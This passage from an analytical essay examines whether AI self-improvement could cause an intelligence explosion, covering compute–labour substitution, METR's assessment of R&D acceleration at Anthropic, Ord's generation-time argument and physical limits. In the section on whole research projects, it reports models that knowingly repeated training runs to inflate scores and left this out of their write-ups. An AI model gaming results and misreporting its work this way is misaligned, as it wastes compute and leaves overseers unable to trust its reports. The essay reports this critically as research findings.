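- If σ is exactly 1, F equals K^γ L^(1−γ). Extra researchers always help, but they count for less than they would without the shortage. The loop exponent, p, is 1 + (1−γ)λ − β.
- If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for the missing chips, and p is 1 + λ − β, as in the model without experiments.

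For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. If σ is above 1, p is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of one-half, p is 0.9 and growth slows. If σ is below 1, p falls towards 0.6 as research input nears its ceiling.

The table shows how much research input rises when only the number of researchers grows. It assumes that labour and computing power start out equally important:

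| σ | 1,000 times as many researchers | A million times as many | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 8-fold | 14-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.89 | 16-fold | 76-fold | about 325-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | none |
| 2.58 | 330-fold | about 320,000-fold | none |

A σ slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a very large increase in research. If σ is 0.5, a fixed number of chips would stop the process almost immediately.

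### One dataset with two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the relative price of computing power falls by 10 percent and companies use about 10 percent more of it per employee, σ is about 1. A larger increase in use means a higher σ.

They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline version, K is the computing power available for research. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could easily replace computing power.

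In the second version, K is the number of experiments that a company could run at roughly the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

The estimates differ so much because the largest models grew faster than computing power became cheaper. Suppose the price of computing power falls by 90 percent while the largest model comes to need 100 times as much computing power. An experiment of a fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but a full-sized one costs ten times as much. While models were growing, companies shifted their spending from wages towards computing. If the relevant price is that of a fixed-size experiment, they switched to something that had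 become cheaper. If it is that of a full-sized experiment, they spent more on something that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

Both versions have serious problems. The baseline uses better data, but adding the size of training runs changed its result, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. The second version depends on research computing, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of full-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

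Even the baseline estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. With a standard error of 0.10, it also isn't clearly different from 1.

More years of the same kind of data wouldn't necessarily help, because computing power, model size and staff numbers have all grown together. An experiment could separate their effects, for instance by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to estimate σ.

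### Getting more research from the same chips

If researchers can predict how a method will work at full size from a test that uses a thousandth of the computing power, they can run a thousand such tests in place of one full-size test. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, this one-time gain doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To keep up with a growing AI workforce, researchers would have to make reliable predictions from ever smaller tests.

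Choosing experiments more carefully has a similar limit. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, a researcher who could always pick that one in advance would skip the other 19 and get 20 times as many improvements from the same chips. After that, better judgement would help only if it led to ideas that bring larger improvements.

More efficient software could help repeatedly, because the self-improvement loop produces it. DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve has already found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. Suppose each doubling of efficiency also halves the computing power an experiment needs. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so research input doubles for any value of σ. Experiments are then no longer a bottleneck, and the loop exponent returns to 1 + λ − β.

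This works only if experiments of the same size stay useful. If a company uses each efficiency gain to train a more powerful model, and has to test new ideas on models of similar power, each experiment becomes more demanding as fast as the software improves, so the number of full-sized experiments stays the same. The value of σ may therefore matter less than whether researchers can keep learning from small models while the largest ones improve.

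The supply of chips is also growing. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the growth of computing power at threefold a year. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

By this rule, tripling computing power each year raises research input about 1.6-fold a year, even if AI doesn't help researchers at all. If σ is below 1, more chips also raise the ceiling on research input, but research growth then depends more on how fast companies can add chips than on how fast AI improves.

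Greenblatt's rule is the case where σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of 0.45. If the number of chips stayed fixed, an explosion would require returns to research, r, above about 1.8. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, and most of that range is below this threshold.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1, each researcher's total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

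This result hardly depends on σ. It is 2.75 if σ is 0.5 and 3.07 if σ is 3. If coding were a poor substitute for other work, researchers would not write eight times as much code unless it took very little time to write, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If σ were 0, code output could at most double. Kwa concludes that σ between coding and other research work is probably at least 0.5, which is some evidence against a severe bottleneck in human labour.

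Kwa's preferred estimate is about 2.5-fold, partly because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. The true figure could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, if much of the extra code is barely useful, or if people produce it for fun. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. In an earlier METR study, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

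When researchers work faster, research as a whole speeds up by a smaller factor. By Greenblatt's rule, the 2.8-fold gain would make research only 1.8 times as fast without extra computing power. To double the speed of research, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive.

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, along with staffing and training records. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

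Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports. Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Method | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
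|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (interval of 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of benchmark tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |

The interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had improved its models relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

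METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, that means AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This matches the figure from Greenblatt's rule, but both estimates are so rough that the match may be a coincidence.

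AI may have contributed by making ideas quicker to test. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on Slack, employees' average estimate was that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make research almost four times as fast. Either the employees overestimated their gains or the rest of the process holds research back more than the rule implies.

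Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Benchmarks mostly measure tasks with clear answers, so progress in open-ended research could be slower.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed too. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the speed-up below twofold in the public version but acknowledged in the private one that it might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in a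 securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it.

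Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own account that its systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. If that work had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research, AI would also have had to help substantially with the work that people still led.

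### Can AI do a whole research project?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can carry out research from the first idea to the final result. Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently invented and that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes.

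Sol's best method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Adjusting for slower training and excluding gains from repeated runs reduced this to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced better scores, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. This behaviour is especially harmful when computing power is scarce, because it ties up chips and forces people to check every result.

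Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorized the human method, so the task no longer required them to come up with a new idea. They still failed to match the original result. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

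The test covers only one invention, so it gives a rough picture of what AI can do. Its results are compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up research a great deal by implementing people's ideas, even if it can't yet complete a good project alone. Owen and Bye add that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Will the speed-up compound?

Cotra calculates from a simple extrapolation of METR's finding that if the acceleration compounds, it leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation from the same finding, though he allows that bottlenecks could intervene.

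METR measured a single increase in the rate of progress. An intelligence explosion requires the rate to keep rising as AI improves. After seeing newer unreleased models, METR found a lasting increase more plausible than a one-time jump in capability, but progress could continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

A twofold speed-up in research is consistent with very different values of σ. Under Greenblatt's rule, if computing power grows no faster than before, AI has to make researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research, 12 times as productive to quadruple it, and 44 times as productive to increase it eightfold. Each doubling is harder than the last, but research speed has no upper limit. If σ is 0.5 and labour and computing power start out equally important, even infinitely productive researchers can only double research input. A second doubling would require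 more chips or experiments that use less computing power.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against a limit as low as twofold, though readers can see little of the evidence behind METR's finding. If AI doubled the speed of research again while computing power grew no faster than before, that would be much stronger evidence that computing power isn't limiting research.

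## Delays, physical limits and how long acceleration could last

How far returns must hold up depends on the claim. A quantity can become infinite only if returns hold up without end. Thorstad's version of the singularity hypothesis requires them to hold up while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude. Fitting three years of AI progress into one requires much less. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase, which the paper equates with a single step such as the one between OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

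### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the loop equation, dA/dt = kA^p, all growth that is faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this results from the choice of equation. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A·log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A does, so growth is super-exponential. Yet A never becomes infinite.

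The test is how long the whole climb takes. If f(A) is the speed of growth at level A, a small step of size dA takes dA/f(A). The climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity therefore takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

For f(A) = A², infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, because the later ones take almost no time. With A·log A, if A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next three take 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 years. The doublings keep getting shorter, but too slowly for the total time to be finite.

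This growth is still extremely fast. A doubles 7 times in three years and 1,023 times in ten. A hyperbola with p = 1.1 and the same first doubling time doubles only 16 times in ten years, although it becomes infinite in the fifteenth year.

Ord thinks the equation could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other's work. He later discovered that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this form, since Kurzweil found it hard to explain "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". But if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work, growth could easily fall outside the narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic.

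### Every round takes time

Ord's more important argument concerns delays. In the equations so far, an improvement speeds up research as soon as it appears. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of this process the generation time.

Suppose that each round adds A² to A and always takes a year. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², becomes infinite after one year, when the version with yearly rounds has reached 2. With yearly rounds, A is finite on every date because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some fixed minimum, such as a day.

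Doubling times can be misleading here. A doubles once in the first year and rises 1,807-fold in the fifth, or one doubling every 34 days on average. Anyone who tracked only the doubling time would see it shrink towards zero and might expect a singularity, even though each round still takes a year.

For A to become infinite, the generation times have to shrink towards zero, and they have to do so quickly. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, the total has no limit:

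| Rounds completed | Years needed if every round takes a year | Years needed with rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3… | Years needed with rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | just under 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | just under 2 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 14.4 | just under 2 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | 2 |

By Ord's theorem, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite and the total gains grow without bound. The condition on the gains is much weaker than the one on the times, because the gains can stay constant or even shrink. If the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, gains of 1 each time are enough, and so are gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

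Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of the round, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. In another, they shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and each round adds only 1/n. Suppose A starts at 1 in both and the first round takes one year. Only the second process becomes infinite, and it takes a century to do so. After 25 months, A has 620 digits in the first process and is about 3 in the second. Whether a curve has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much A grows in the first few years.

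### How short can a round get?

In Solomonoff's model, computing speed becomes infinite in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might redesign the software around it in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, so the gains would probably run out quickly. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

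Davidson and colleagues give similar figures. Training a leading model takes about three months. Chipmakers would need roughly a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist, and new chip factories take years to build. AI might shorten all these delays, but Davidson and colleagues now think it very unlikely that AI will go from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, which Bostrom called a fast takeoff.

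Even so, they suggest that effective compute might, at the theoretical limit, double about once a day, a hundred times faster than it has recently. One of their reasons is that, by a simple calculation, a pair of fruit flies can multiply to about 200 adults in eight days, each with a new brain. They concede that flexible computer chips might take longer to make than a fly's brain.

Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth stops accelerating unless the proportional gain per round keeps rising. Suppose each round improves A by 50 percent and AI shortens the rounds from a year to a month. Annual growth then rises from 1.5-fold to 130-fold and stays there. Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would be exponential at the pace of human research, accelerate only while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a much faster exponential rate, and finally slow down near a ceiling.

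### What measurements can show

Researchers can measure returns only over the range that AI has already covered, while a singularity depends on the whole curve. If p is 1.2 while A grows a thousandfold and then stays at 0.8, A never becomes infinite, but it does if p is 0.8 at first and later stays at 1.2. Without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, returns measured over a finite stretch can therefore neither prove nor exclude an explosion. Thorstad made part of this argument when he objected that Chalmers's Turing example samples a single point.

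Ord also imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure remains finite on every date, though its early growth may look like the start of a hyperbola. He still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the exponent is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their current generation times.

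Some measures can become infinite without anything strange happening. The average time between mistakes, for example, becomes infinite when a system stops making them. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the original equations went to infinity only because of the coordinates physicists had chosen. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, is a similar measure. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but the system might still be less creative than people or learn less from each example. Switching to a logarithmic scale such as Elo doesn't create such an infinity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date.

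### How far away are the ceilings?

A ceiling is different from diminishing returns. In the economists' research equation, harder ideas can slow growth but never stop it, which Ord attributes to the simple form of the equation. One can add a ceiling by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and eventually dominates:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While A is far below K, growth is almost exponential. When A reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has halved, and it falls toward zero as A approaches K. A similar term can end super-exponential growth.

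Thorstad argues that chips are already running into physical limits. Packing more transistors into the same area has greatly increased the energy that flows through it, and too much energy overheats the chip. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which makes them hard to manufacture and exposes them to quantum effects. New chip plants cost billions of dollars, and it takes time to mine the materials, build the plants and supply the power.

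Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much room is left:

| Source of progress | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Better software | About a trillionfold |
| Better chips, current technology | About 200-fold |
| Better chips, at the limit for ordinary computing | About 3 million-fold |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 300,000-fold |
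| More chips, using all the sun's energy | A further billionfold |

Landauer's principle limits the energy efficiency of ordinary computing, because erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. One joule therefore allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought assumes that a simple calculation erases ten bits, which allows 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit.

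Real chips also use a lot of energy to move data. By the figures in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), fetching one bit from memory takes more than 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation. Forethought's position on current chip technology is close to Thorstad's, since a 200-fold improvement is fewer than eight doublings.

There is more room to add chips, but this would require an enormous amount of construction. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. It supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy. Neither could happen quickly unless AI and robots greatly shortened construction times.

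The main disagreement is about software. Thorstad suggests that decades of work on search algorithms and neural networks may already have brought software close to its best achievable performance. Some limit must exist, because a fixed set of chips can run only finitely many programs, and none can outperform the best of them.

The human brain is the best reason to think that this limit is far away. Forethought estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, and assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29. If each calculation is equally useful in both, software could become 100,000 times more efficient by matching the brain. Brains are probably not optimal, because evolution searched blindly and under biological constraints, and people spend little of their time on focused study. Davidson and Houlden think these factors leave room for another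 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 7, to get its trillionfold total.

A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings. In the earlier example with p = 1.2, the first ten doublings take 5.8 times as long as the first one, and the remaining 30 add only 1.9 times the length of the first. If the first doubling took three months, the last would take about ten hours. Delays would probably stop the acceleration before it reached a ceiling this distant, unless rounds became extremely short or each one brought an enormous gain.

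### Three years of progress in one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden use such estimates to forecast about a 60 percent chance that, once AI has automated AI research, better software would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year. They ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. For the returns to research, r, their central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

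Much of the forecast rests on judgement. Its estimate of how far software could improve beyond the brain comes from interviews in which people guessed the size of the possible gains, and others reviewed the results. In the comments under the paper, the author called these estimates especially speculative. He also accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than in the simulations, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. It would also give more weight to a low ceiling, which could stop software before it had improved a thousandfold.

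A burst of about that size is one of three scenarios that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible. In it, software rapidly improves a thousandfold before progress slows. Better chips and more factories later restart the acceleration, slowly at first because of the longer delays. In another of their scenarios, software and chip design can't accelerate progress by themselves, so acceleration starts only gradually, after AI has also automated chip production. Ord, however, thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to the summary of a July 2026 interview by podcast host Robert Wiblin.

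### A burst that ends

Ord nevertheless thinks even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace never rose again, each year would bring a decade's progress, although the shape of the growth curve would not change. A company three months ahead of its rival would have a lead equivalent to 30 months at the old pace. If a government took two years to pass a law, AI would make 20 years of progress in the meantime.

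Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise warns that there would be too little time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

A burst that soon levels off does not support the strong form of the singularity hypothesis. A thousandfold rise in effective compute falls far short of showing that machines will surpass people by as much as Thorstad requires. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He could therefore accept Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent forecast and still reject the strong hypothesis, because the forecast covers only the first few of the many orders of magnitude that the hypothesis requires.
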